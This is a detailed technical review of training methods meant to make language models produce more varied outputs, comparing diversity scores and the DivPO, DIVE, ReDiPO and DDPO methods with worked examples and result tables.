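D(i) = (K − size of the cluster containing response i) / (K − 1)

The dark-mode joke and the paraphrase form a cluster of two, so each scores (4 − 2)/3, or 2/3. The manager joke and the no-idea joke are each alone in a cluster, so each scores 1.

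Taken literally, the definition printed in the DARLING paper would reward repetition. Li and colleagues define the score as an average distance, then set the distance equal to a classifier output that is 1 when two responses are equivalent. This gives the dark-mode joke and its paraphrase 1/3 each and the other two jokes 0. The worked example in the paper's figure gives 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the distance must be 1 when two responses are *not* equivalent. Albalak and colleagues write the cluster formula in this corrected form.

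Averaging the verdicts on all pairs gives the same score as counting clusters only if the verdicts are consistent. Suppose a classifier matches joke A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The fraction of the other two jokes that each joke differs from is then 1/2 for A, 0 for B and 1/2 for C. If A and B are put in one cluster and C in another, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 1. C's score doubles even though the classifier's verdicts are the same.

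Mistakes also make the score noisy. Li and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 test pairs, compared with 79 for the original NoveltyBench classifier. Suppose a classifier has a one-in-five chance of getting each comparison wrong, and a response's score is the share of the other seven responses in its group that the classifier judges different. A response unlike all the others would score 0.80 on average, and one with a single equivalent 0.71. Chance errors would typically move either score by about 0.15, so the order within a single group would often be wrong. These errors would mostly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent mistake, such as treating a longer explanation as a new answer, would not.

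A yes-or-no judgment also loses information that a graded distance keeps. All eight responses score 1 if they fall into different clusters and 0 if they fall into the same one, so in either case none is preferred for being more different. An embedding distance would still rank them.

A graded score continues to reward distance after two answers are already different, so it can favour an odd answer over one that is merely new. It can also reward a longer or stranger version of the same idea. In *Creative Priming*, the version of the model with larger embedding distances produced no more classes of response than the other version. A yes-or-no score gives no extra reward once the classifier accepts a difference, so it seems better for getting separate ideas. A graded score makes more sense for style, where differences are often a matter of degree.

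### Asking a language model

A language model can compare the whole group at once. Lanchantin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a numbered list of responses and asked it to pick the most unique one, then used a second prompt to find the least unique. The prompt listed unusual words, word rarity and phrase structure as criteria. These criteria suit lists of five words, but they could lead a judge to choose the paraphrase from the four jokes. A prompt about punchlines might produce a different choice.

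The judge chooses a response instead of returning a number. That choice is enough to build a preference pair, but GRPO needs a reward for every response. A program could rank all K responses by repeatedly removing the judge's choice and asking again, but this would take K − 1 calls.

Different judges may also make different choices. *One Model, Many Modes* had five language models rate the same individual responses for quality and novelty, and the same sets of ten responses for diversity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between the models was 0.59 for quality, 0.65 for novelty and 0.39 for diversity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is indirect evidence about Lanchantin and colleagues' method, because rating a set is a different task from choosing one response.

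The type of measure can also affect which method looks best. On NoveltyBench prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, sampling under several optimized system prompts was the most diverse method by embedding distance. The main language-model judge gave that method 3.36 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for sampling over several turns of a conversation.

### What group size changes

With only two responses, both get the same mean distance, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. Their cluster scores are also equal, since both responses score 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they aren't. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that with two responses, diversity has no effect on the GRPO advantage when the reward uses mean distance.

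This affects a large part of Chung and colleagues' data, which are stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. At least half of the 95,805 training prompts had only two stories, and these prompts account for about a quarter to a third of all the stories. The two stories for each of these prompts have equal deviations, so the rescaling gives each story a weight of 1 and diversity has no effect on training for these prompts.

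The four-word score can still differ between two responses, but the difference isn't useful. The sequences they share are the same for both, so the longer response usually has a larger unshared portion and scores higher. Adding responses can only lower a response's score or leave it unchanged, because a new response may contain a sequence that was previously unique to it. Inverse word frequency can also differ between two responses, and negative log-probability doesn't depend on group size.

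The cluster score estimates how rare an idea is, while negative log-probability measures how rare the exact wording is. A larger group makes the cluster score's estimate more accurate. Suppose the policy tells one joke half the time, in various wordings. When that joke appears in a group of four, there is a 1 in 8 chance that none of the other three responses repeats it, in which case it scores 1, as if it were rare. In a group of eight, the chance falls to 1 in 128. With a perfect classifier, the joke's average score is 0.5 for both group sizes, which is one minus its probability.

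### What each score costs

The table counts calls beyond those needed to generate the responses.

| Score | Model calls for K responses | With K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | None if the program saved the probabilities, otherwise K | 0 or 8 |
| Inverse word frequency | None | 0 |
| Four-word sequences | None | 0 |
| Mean embedding distance | K encoder passes | 8 |
| Semantic partition | Between K − 1 and K(K − 1)/2 classifier passes | 7 to 28 |
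| Most and least different, chosen by a language model | 2 calls, each with a list of responses | 2 |

The range for the partition assumes the sorting procedure that Zhang and colleagues use for Distinct. Each new response needs only one comparison if all the responses are equivalent, but every pair must be compared if they are all different, so the number of comparisons rises as the policy becomes more varied. The four jokes take four comparisons, out of a maximum of six.

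Li and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 32 prompts at a time, with eight responses to each. At that scale, embedding distance takes 256 encoder passes per step, and the partition takes 224 to 896 classifier passes, each on a pair of responses. Both should take little compute compared with generating the responses, because the classifier is far smaller than the policy and processes a pair in one pass, while the policy needs a pass for every new token.

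Two calls to a language model can take more compute than all of these passes if the model is large. Lanchantin and colleagues used a judge with about 50 times as many parameters as the policy they were training. They built the preference pairs for their story task before training began, partly to avoid calling scoring models at every step.

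## Can a model learn variety from which pairs it is shown?

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so one way to encourage variety is to change which responses are paired. Developers who build their own pairs often sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst, regardless of how common either is. In diverse preference optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues instead pair a good response that is unusual with a bad one that is common. They wanted to make good responses more likely than bad ones, as in ordinary DPO, but also to make all the good responses about equally likely.

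### How DivPO builds a pair

For each prompt, a program takes these steps:

1. It samples N responses from the policy and scores each one with a reward model.
2. It puts the responses with rewards near the top into a chosen set, and those with rewards near the bottom into a rejected set.
3. It takes the response with the highest diversity score from the chosen set, and the one with the lowest diversity score from the rejected set.
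4. It adds these two responses to the training data as y⁺ and y⁻.

A threshold ρ decides what counts as near the top or bottom. It is a share of the distance between the lowest and highest rewards for that prompt:

chosen set: s(i) ≥ s(max) − ρ · (s(max) − s(min))

rejected set: s(i) ≤ s(min) + ρ · (s(max) − s(min))

where s(i) is the reward of response i. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss without any change.

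Suppose someone asks a model for a joke about programming, and the model samples eight responses with rewards from 0 to 1. The numbers are hypothetical, and each response's diversity score is its negative log-probability.

| Response | Reward | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-mode joke | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Manager joke | 0.85 | 4.6 |
| No-idea joke | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| A weak pun about keyboards | 0.60 | 5.2 |
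| A joke about coffee | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| A riddle with no answer | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| A definition of programming | 0.10 | 5.8 |
| Half a sentence | 0.00 | 7.5 |

At ρ = 25%, the chosen set contains the three jokes with rewards of at least 0.75, and the manager joke is selected because it has the highest diversity score of the three. The rejected set contains the three responses with rewards of at most 0.25, and the unanswered riddle is selected because it has the lowest diversity score. The model learns to prefer the manager joke to the riddle. The dark-mode joke has the highest reward but isn't in the pair, so it doesn't get the boost that ordinary DPO would give it.

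At ρ = 0, one set contains only the dark-mode joke and the other only the half sentence, which is the pair ordinary DPO would use. At ρ = 50%, every response belongs to a set, and the weak pun about keyboards replaces the manager joke as the chosen response. A higher threshold gives the program more unusual responses to choose from but also lets in worse ones.

Because the threshold depends on the range of rewards, one very bad response can change it a lot. If seven responses had rewards between 0.8 and 1 and the eighth had a reward of 0, all seven would be in the chosen set at ρ = 25%. The program would then pick the most unusual of the seven, even if it were clearly the worst of them.

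### Inventing people

The first experiment used only one prompt, which asked for a random person in JSON and often led Llama 3.1 8B to produce the name Astrid. The reward was 1 if the output was valid JSON with a name, a city and an occupation and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. Because all valid answers had the same reward, Lanchantin and colleagues put all of them in both sets and paired the rarest valid person with the most common one. They also paired random valid outputs with random invalid ones so that the model would keep to the format.

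The ordinary DPO baseline used valid outputs as chosen responses and invalid ones as rejected responses. The researchers trained each method both offline, with pairs from the original model, and online, with new pairs from the current policy at every step. They then sampled 10,000 outputs from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. The table shows this ratio averaged over the three attributes. The last column is calculated from the other two columns.

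| Model | Different values, as a share of valid outputs | Valid outputs | Different values in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,100 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 120 |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,030 |
| Offline DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,440 |
| Offline DivPO, probability | 45.7% | 97.3% | 4,450 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 850 |
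| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,400 |
| Online DivPO, probability | 46.3% | 98.3% | 4,550 |

The best result in the abstract, 45.6% more diverse attributes, is the gap in percentage points between online DivPO (54.1%) and online DPO (8.5%), so DivPO produced more than six times as many different values. It also spread the names much more evenly than the original model did.

The original model's 24.1% is harder to compare with the others because fewer than half of its outputs were valid, and the share of different values usually falls as a sample grows and repeats accumulate. Offline DPO has a lower share than the original model but produced almost twice as many different values in the same number of attempts, so this comparison doesn't show that it reduced variety. Online DPO had both a lower share and a lower number of different values, which is better evidence of collapse.

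Training online had opposite effects on the two methods. Under ordinary DPO, a common name is more likely to appear in a chosen response, which makes it more common in the next batch. DivPO recounts the names in each batch, so a name that has become common moves to the rejected side. Training online instead of offline raised DivPO's share by about nine points when the diversity score was word frequency, but made almost no difference when the score was probability.

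Training length also differed, which may explain some of this. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest rate of valid outputs from each run. That checkpoint came after 400 steps for online DPO and 350 for online DivPO with word frequency, but after only 50 for offline DPO and both versions of DivPO with probability.

The quality measures are also weak. The ArmoRM reward model gave all the models in the table nearly the same average score, between 0.134 and 0.142. The best DivPO model produced about 5,200 different first names and 6,500 different occupations, but the test for valid JSON doesn't check whether any of them are real. Some of the occupations may be variants of each other, such as "baker" and "pastry baker".

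### Keywords for stories

In the second experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked the 8B model for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. They generated 6,000 titles with Llama 3.1 405B, using 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The 8B model wrote 100 lists for each training title, and ArmoRM scored them. The researchers built one pair per title and trained offline for 1,000 steps.

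For each test title, they counted the different words in 16 lists, which together contain 80 words. They also used ArmoRM to compare the lists with the original model's. The DivPO rows in the table use probability as the diversity score.

| Model | Different words, out of 80 | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 87% |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
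| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

The paper's headline result for stories is a 74.6% increase in diversity with win rates similar to those of standard baselines. The increase is from 31.1 to 54.3 words, so it comes from ρ = 30%, where the win rate is 16 points lower than DPO's. At ρ = 10%, the win rate matches DPO's, but the model uses only 10% more words.

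Even that 10% is uncertain. DivPO at ρ = 1% should choose nearly the same pairs as ordinary DPO, yet it produced 16% fewer different words. The two runs may have used different values of β, since the researchers tried several for DPO, or results may vary that much from run to run. The larger gains at higher thresholds are too big and regular for either possibility to explain, since the number of different words rises with each step from ρ = 1% to 50%.

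DivPO at ρ = 30% also produces 14% more distinct words than the original model and earns a higher average reward. Part of the gain in reward probably comes from following the instruction more often, because during testing the researchers gave a reward of 0 to any list that didn't contain exactly five words.

The paper repeats the experiment with the other two diversity scores, word frequency and the judgement of Llama 3.1 405B. It names probability as the best of the three, but this depends on the threshold. At ρ = 20%, word frequency gave almost as many different words as probability, 43.0, with a slightly higher win rate of 79%. At thresholds where both had win rates of around 54%, probability gave 64.6 words and word frequency 55.3. The language-model judge gave fewer words than word frequency at similar win rates.

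To produce full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues put each list of keywords into a prompt and asked the original Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, for a one-paragraph story that included them. With keywords from DPO, 16 stories contained 708 different words on average, compared with 814 with keywords from DivPO at ρ = 30%. This 15% increase was much smaller than the increase in the keywords themselves. The average reward fell slightly, from 0.1638 to 0.1600.

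The DivPO lists had only about 23 more distinct keywords per title, but the stories had 106 more distinct words, so the new keywords seem to have changed the surrounding text as well. The same model wrote the stories each time, and only its prompts became more varied. The result therefore doesn't show that DivPO can train a model to write varied stories when a user gives it only a title.

### General requests

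The last experiment is closer to ordinary use. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 10,000 WildChat prompts and trained Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates in the table use the benchmark's length correction, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

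| Model | Different words in 32 responses | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 1,178 | 44.1% | 1,835 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 1,909 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

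The best evidence for DivPO is its comparison with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO improved the win rate but reduced the number of different words by more than a quarter. DivPO at ρ = 40% kept the improvement and produced a slightly larger number of different words than the original model. The abstract reports 46.2% more diversity than DPO and a 2.4% better win rate, but the win-rate gain is relative and equals only one percentage point. The standard error for the uncorrected win rates is about 1.4 points, so the DivPO and DPO models are about equally good on this test.

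Longer responses contain more unique words, which probably accounts for some of the gain at ρ = 40% and much of it at ρ = 50%. Length can't explain the result at ρ = 20%, where the responses were shorter than DPO's but still had 18% more unique words. These word counts don't measure how many different ideas the responses contain.

The best threshold depends on how many responses the program samples. Lanchantin and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt, using ArmoRM to score the trained models on about 470 other prompts. With 16 responses, raising ρ to 40% lowered the average reward only slightly, from DPO's 0.1803 to 0.1764. With 64 responses, the same threshold lowered it from 0.1791 to 0.1442. The drop is likely larger because the least probable response in a large set is stranger than in a small one. A developer who samples more responses would therefore need a lower threshold.

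### When the only fault is being common

In the experiment on people, DivPO rejects a response only because the model gives it often. Making that response less likely makes sense if every valid answer should be equally likely. However, some names and occupations are more common than others, so a realistic population would have many nurses and few falconers. DivPO cannot represent this target. A developer could stop training early or choose a different diversity score, but the rule always trains the model toward the rarer of two equally good answers.

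The loss doesn't even stop at equality. Suppose the original model produces Astrid 15 times as often as Wanda, and a pair tells it to prefer Wanda. At the start, the DPO loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. By the time the two names are equally likely, their odds have changed by a factor of 15. At β = 0.1, the value used in all the DivPO experiments, this gives

β · log 15 = 0.27 and −log σ(0.27) = 0.57

The strength of each update is proportional to one minus the σ term, and this difference has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43. More training on the same pair would therefore keep raising Wanda's probability relative to Astrid's almost as strongly as before. In offline training, unless other pairs counteract this, only ending training or choosing a good checkpoint prevents it. Online training can correct itself, because once Wanda is more common than Astrid, the program will tend to put Wanda on the rejected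 side.

When rewards do differ, the chosen response is usually both better and rarer than the rejected one, so the model can reduce the loss by learning to prefer quality alone. In the joke example, the manager joke is chosen over a riddle with no answer, and a model could learn from this pair that riddles need answers without learning anything about variety. A higher threshold brings the two rewards closer together, but it also admits weaker responses to the chosen set.

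DivPO also discards most of the responses it samples. For the keyword task, the policy generated 500,000 lists and ArmoRM scored them, but only 10,000 (2%) ended up in training pairs. In the experiment on general requests, two of every 32 responses were used for training. Ordinary DPO discards just as many when it uses only the best and worst responses. Still, the discarded responses include other good, unusual answers that the model could have learned from.

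Lanchantin and colleagues say the main limitation is instead that the method needs a loss that works with preference pairs, so it doesn't work with GRPO.

### Bringing back lost answers

Choosing pairs carefully can't directly promote an answer that the model never produces. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 responses and less than a 2% chance among 16. The model might still learn from other prompts to prefer unusual answers in general. But if earlier training has removed most of the alternatives, there may be little variety in the responses to choose from.

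*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) addresses this problem for a model that repeatedly trains on its own solutions to math problems. In each round, the model writes several solutions to every problem, and a program sorts them into correct and incorrect by their final answers. DIVE pools these with the solutions from all earlier rounds, including any approaches the model has since stopped using.

A program then selects up to five correct and five incorrect solutions per problem. It starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds whichever one makes the selected set most diverse. DIVE thus varies both the correct and the incorrect solutions, while DivPO rejects the most typical bad response. Qin and colleagues found that selecting for diversity alone could reduce accuracy, so they first removed solutions whose embeddings were far from all the rest. The training loss combines DPO with a term that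 directly raises the probability of the chosen solution.

DIVE was tested on Mistral 7B, a small open model, for up to six rounds. The table compares versions of the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 50 solutions per problem in each round. Diversity is the mean embedding distance between correct solutions.

| Training method | Diversity | Accuracy with one attempt | Solved at least once in 50 attempts |
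|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| Earlier solutions added | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| Diverse selection | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| Both (DIVE) | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |

Most of the gain came from selecting for variety. Adding earlier solutions without this selection helped only a little, and it sometimes reduced diversity on MATH, a harder set of problems. Sampling more solutions without the selection didn't help. On GSM8K, the ordinary method gave less diverse results with 50 solutions per problem than with 10.

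With the selection in place, keeping old solutions gave more diversity than sampling extra new ones from the current model. Qin and colleagues tried both ways of growing the pool from 10 solutions to 60 over six rounds. Keeping old solutions required generating 60 solutions per problem in total instead of 210. This suggests that variety lost in early rounds is hard to recover by sampling.

The extra variety didn't clearly help the model solve more problems. On GSM8K, nearly every problem already had a correct solution among 50 attempts, so there was little room for improvement. On MATH, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 58.0% to 61.0% when the researchers sampled 10 solutions per round but fell from 60.6% to 58.6% when they sampled 50. They found more distinct sequences of equations on GSM8K, so the variety wasn't only in the wording. Mathematics has answers that a program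 can check, so these results may not carry over to jokes or stories.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, instead look in the base model for answers the tuned model has lost. Their method, ReDiPO, samples 16 responses from each model. The tuned model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, with the aim of keeping their content, and ReDiPO then removes unsafe and poor responses. It scores each remaining response by its embedding distance to the nearest other response, so near-copies score close to zero.

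ReDiPO then pairs two responses with similar rewards and marks the more unusual one as preferred. This is meant to separate variety from quality, which DivPO's pairs usually mix. For each prompt, it keeps the quarter of pairs whose responses differ most in diversity, and trains the tuned model on them with ordinary DPO.

Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with their own implementation of DivPO on 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The table gives Distinct over ten responses.

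| Model | Before training | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

When prompted for one style of combat sport, the Llama model and its DPO and DivPO versions nearly always generated "boxing". The ReDiPO version also produced "wrestling", "judo" and "karate".

DivPO didn't meaningfully increase Distinct on any model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two papers' results partly agree, although this finding seems to contradict the original ones. In both papers, DPO made the model's output much less varied, and DivPO prevented most or all of that loss. In the original experiment on general requests, DivPO at thresholds from 10% to 30% also left the model using fewer different words than before training. The evidence that DivPO limits the loss of variety from DPO is stronger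 than the evidence that it restores variety removed by earlier training.

The new comparison also has limits. Samuel and colleagues ran each method once, used a different set of prompts, and trained with LoRA, which updates a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. DivPO also depends heavily on its threshold. However, Distinct is meant to ignore rewording, while the original paper mostly counted words, so DivPO may have made the wording more varied without adding many new answers.

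It is also unclear which part of ReDiPO causes the improvement. On Olmo 3 7B, choosing pairs at random from the same filtered responses gave a Distinct score of 5.76, close to the score before training. Like the results for DIVE, this shows that a richer pool of responses adds little variety unless the pairs favour unusual answers. Allowing pairs with any difference in reward still gave 7.18, so mixing quality with variety can't be the main reason that DivPO did worse. Using the base model's responses without rewriting them gave 6.64. No test removed the base model's responses, which would have shown directly whether the missing answers were the problem.

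The gains came with some loss of quality. Llama 3.1 8B followed 74% of a set of checkable instructions before training, 68% after ReDiPO and 60% after DivPO. Qwen3 4B's score for multi-turn conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10 with ReDiPO, although the margins of error overlap. The rewriting also changed the topic of some responses. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten responses from each model and found that only 70% of Qwen's kept the original topic at least in part.

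## Can a model learn variety by giving rare good examples more weight?

DivPO trains on a few of the responses to each prompt and discards the rest. Chung and colleagues instead keep most of the responses they have and let some pairs count more than others. Their method, diversified DPO (DDPO), multiplies the loss for each pair by the deviation of the chosen response, which is its average embedding distance to the other responses to the same prompt:

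−δ⁺ · log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here δ⁺ is the rescaled deviation of the chosen response y⁺. A well-liked story that resembles few others therefore changes the model more than a well-liked story that resembles many. The rejected response's deviation does not affect the pair's weight.

Chung and colleagues apply the same idea to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains the base model directly, without a reference model or a separate SFT stage. Its loss is the sum of an ordinary imitation term for the chosen response and a term that raises that response's odds, π/(1 − π), relative to the odds of the rejected one. DORPO, the diversified version, multiplies both terms by the deviation. In the imitation term, a story with a weight of 2 counts as much as two copies with a weight of 1.

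### What a weight does to a preference

The weight never changes which response in a pair is preferred, so if readers preferred a typical story to an unusual one, the model still learns that preference, only more weakly. ReDiPO, by contrast, ignores small differences in reward and always marks the more unusual response as preferred.

Over many pairs, though, the weights can change which kind of story the model favours. Suppose stories about quests are typical, stories about court cases are unusual, and each kind wins half of its contests with the other. Ordinary DPO would learn no preference between them. Now give each winning court story a weight of 2 and each winning quest a weight of 0.5. The total loss is lowest when the σ term for preferring a court story equals

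2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

so the model learns as if readers had preferred the court stories 80% of the time. More generally, multiplying the loss by a weight has the same effect on this optimum as adding the weight's logarithm to the reward.

These experiments use β = 0.1. At that value, reaching the optimum exactly would multiply the odds of a court story over a quest by 4¹⁰, or about a million. As with DivPO, the size of the shift therefore depends on how long the model is trained.

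### How deviations become weights

As described earlier, Chung and colleagues stretch the deviations for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, then scale them to add up to the number of stories. For a prompt with four stories, this could give:

| Raw deviation | After stretching | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

The stretched values add up to 2 and there are four stories, so the last step doubles them. Raw deviations of 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.54 would produce the same weights, although those stories are almost equally unusual.

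The most typical story, the one closest to all the others, gets a weight of 0 unless all the deviations are equal. The model therefore learns nothing from a pair that this story wins. If the story loses, the pair gets the winner's weight, so the model can still learn to avoid writing stories like it.

The weights average 1 over all four stories, but training uses only the winners' weights. A prompt's total weight is 3.5 if the two most unusual stories win their pairs and 0.5 if the two most typical ones win. Prompts where readers preferred the unusual stories therefore influence the model far more.

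### Training on Reddit stories

The training stories come from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Chung and colleagues used 421,330 stories for training and 45,868 for testing, averaging about 500 words each. They measured quality by readers' votes. For each prompt, a program first paired stories that were at least five votes apart, then paired the remaining stories with smaller gaps. It used each story at most once, because repeating stories had produced worse models in a pilot study, and it dropped any story left with no partner or only tied ones. Pairing removed about 31% of the available training stories.

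Votes are a noisy measure of quality. The median story had 2 votes and about three quarters had 6 or fewer, while the most popular had 23,079. The stories in many pairs must therefore differ by only a few votes, which could reflect when someone posted as much as how well they wrote. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that some decent stories may have received little attention.

The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For DPO and DDPO, the models first learned to imitate the Reddit stories. Each weighted method had three variants, which measured deviation with a semantic encoder, a style encoder, or both. To test the models, they generated four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. They measured variety with the same two encoders used to set the weights, and quality with a small reward model trained to predict votes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51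 with the real votes, so it could easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

Compared with plain DPO, the semantic variant of DDPO increased variety in meaning, the style variant increased variety in style, and the mixed variant increased both. Predicted quality mostly stayed level or rose, but it fell for Llama with semantic weights and for Mistral with style weights. DORPO showed a similar pattern compared with ORPO.

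The mixed variant of Llama gave the best overall result. Its stories varied in meaning nearly as much as the human ones and slightly less in style. Its predicted quality was close to that of GPT-4o and other leading models of early 2025.

The encoders used to measure variety had also set the training weights, so a model could have learned to score well on them without writing stories that a reader would find more varied. Chung and colleagues also tried measures not used in training, such as how much a file-compression program could shrink a set of stories. The semantic variants tended to score better on these too, but such measures mostly detect repeated wording, so they can't show whether the plots became more varied.

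### How much the human stories contribute

Plain DPO, with no diversity weight, already gave more varied stories than GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was given its earlier stories and told to write something very different. Chung and colleagues suggest that the variety of the human stories in their training data explains this. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite effect with narrow data. The Olmo models that imitated only two teacher models lost 78% of their diversity on a set of questions where people's values differ.

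DPO and DDPO trained on the same stories, so only the gap between them isolates the effect of the weighting. The larger gap between DDPO and GPT-4o also reflects the human data and every other difference between the models.

One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote three stories about a new ruler full of self-doubt and one about a newly promoted manager with the same problem. Plain DPO produced two stories about the burden of ruling, one about a divine ruler who gives up his throne, and one about a king who murders his wife because of a prophecy. DDPO wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a family that hunts sea spirits.

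The DDPO stories are clearly the most varied of the three sets, but the last two stories have no obvious connection to the prompt. The paper prints only one-sentence summaries, so the full stories may have a connection that the summaries leave out. Still, a model can increase its average embedding distance by straying from the request, and a user who asked for a story about a frightened king wouldn't find that variety useful.

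### What the raters preferred

Chung and colleagues also ran a human evaluation of the mixed Llama variant. Each comparison used 50 prompts, and for each prompt raters compared four stories from the variant with four from the other model. They chose which set had the most interesting, highest-quality story and which set was more diverse, or answered that it was hard to decide. The raters were five of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had produced which set. Three of them judged each prompt, and the majority decided. They read 100-word plot summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because reading eight full stories at a time would have been tiring.

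| DDPO compared with | Question | Chose DDPO | Chose the other model | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Highest-quality story | 68% | 24% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | More diverse set | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Plain DPO | Highest-quality story | 50% | 34% | No |
| Plain DPO | More diverse set | 62% | 26% | Yes |

The remaining prompts had no winner. The raters agreed almost perfectly that DDPO was more diverse than GPT-4o, with an agreement score of 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance. When they compared DDPO with plain DPO, their agreement on diversity was only 0.12. The weighting does seem to have an effect, since random disagreement alone should have split the wins about evenly, but even these raters found the effect hard to see.

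The statistical test also makes the difference from plain DPO look more certain than it is. It treats 62% and 26% as results from separate samples, although both come from the same 50 prompts. Among the 44 prompts with a winner, DDPO won 31 and DPO won 13. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time, but the reported figure is less than 0.1%.

The quality results need more caution. The raters read summaries, so they could judge plot but not style. They also compared the sets by the best story in each, which favors a model whose stories vary more in quality. A set with one excellent story and three poor ones could beat a set of four good ones. Although the raters didn't know which model was which, they had designed the method and may have recognized the kind of story it tends to produce.

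### When a prompt has few stories

Collecting many human responses to the same prompt is expensive, so Chung and colleagues tested the method with fewer. They trained the mixed variant of DDPO with different limits on the number of stories per prompt, from four to the full number available. At every limit above four, the model's variety was higher than plain DPO's, and its predicted quality was similar or slightly lower. At four, its predicted quality dropped further.

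They attribute the drop to pairs with a weight of zero, which are more common when a prompt has few stories. A pair gets no weight if its winner is the most typical story for the prompt. If winning is unrelated to deviation, this happens in a quarter of the pairs from four-story prompts, but in only a twelfth of those from twelve-story prompts. The mixed variant has more zeros because it gives no weight to a story with the lowest deviation in either meaning or style. If the two deviations are also unrelated to each other, about 44% of the pairs from a four-story prompt have zero weight, compared with 16% for a twelve-story prompt. The model then has fewer examples of good writing to learn from.

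Raising every weight below 0.1 to 0.1 brought predicted quality back to the level of plain DPO, but it also reduced the gain in variety, mainly variety of meaning. It is surprising that such a small minimum was enough, because a pair with a weight of 0.1 still has only a tenth of the average influence. So lost examples may not fully explain the drop in predicted quality.

Keeping the weights unchanged and using the highest-rated stories as winners also worked, raising predicted quality above that of plain DPO but again losing some variety. With either change, the model still wrote more varied stories than with plain DPO.

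In the same experiment, DivPO usually produced slightly more variety than plain DPO but less than DDPO, and often had slightly higher predicted quality than either. This suggests that with a small, fixed collection of human stories, weighting works better than selection.

However, DivPO had few stories to select from in this comparison. At least three quarters of the prompts had four stories or fewer. When a prompt had no more stories than the limit, Chung and colleagues used all of them, so DivPO could not leave out a typical winner or an unusual loser. Lanchantin and colleagues designed DivPO for a model that generates its own responses, and their experiments used 16 to 100 responses per prompt. How the two methods compare under those conditions is still unknown.

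### What happens to the model's other abilities

Losing other skills is acceptable in a model that only writes stories, but not in a general assistant. Samuel and colleagues compared DDPO with their own method, ReDiPO, on Qwen3 4B. They used 5,500 prompts from the same source as DDPO's original training data and trained with each method for the same number of steps. The table also shows Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned version.

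| Measure | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct, out of 10 | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| Multi-turn conversation, out of 10 | 7.45 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| Followed checkable instructions | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| Gave a harmful answer to a harmful request | 4% | 30% | 8% |

DDPO had the highest Distinct score, which is useful evidence because DDPO was originally designed without the equivalence classifier or NoveltyBench's prompts. But it did much worse on every other measure. The base version of Qwen has a Distinct score of 8.78 and gives harmful answers 41% of the time, so the DDPO model lies between the base model and the assistant on both measures.

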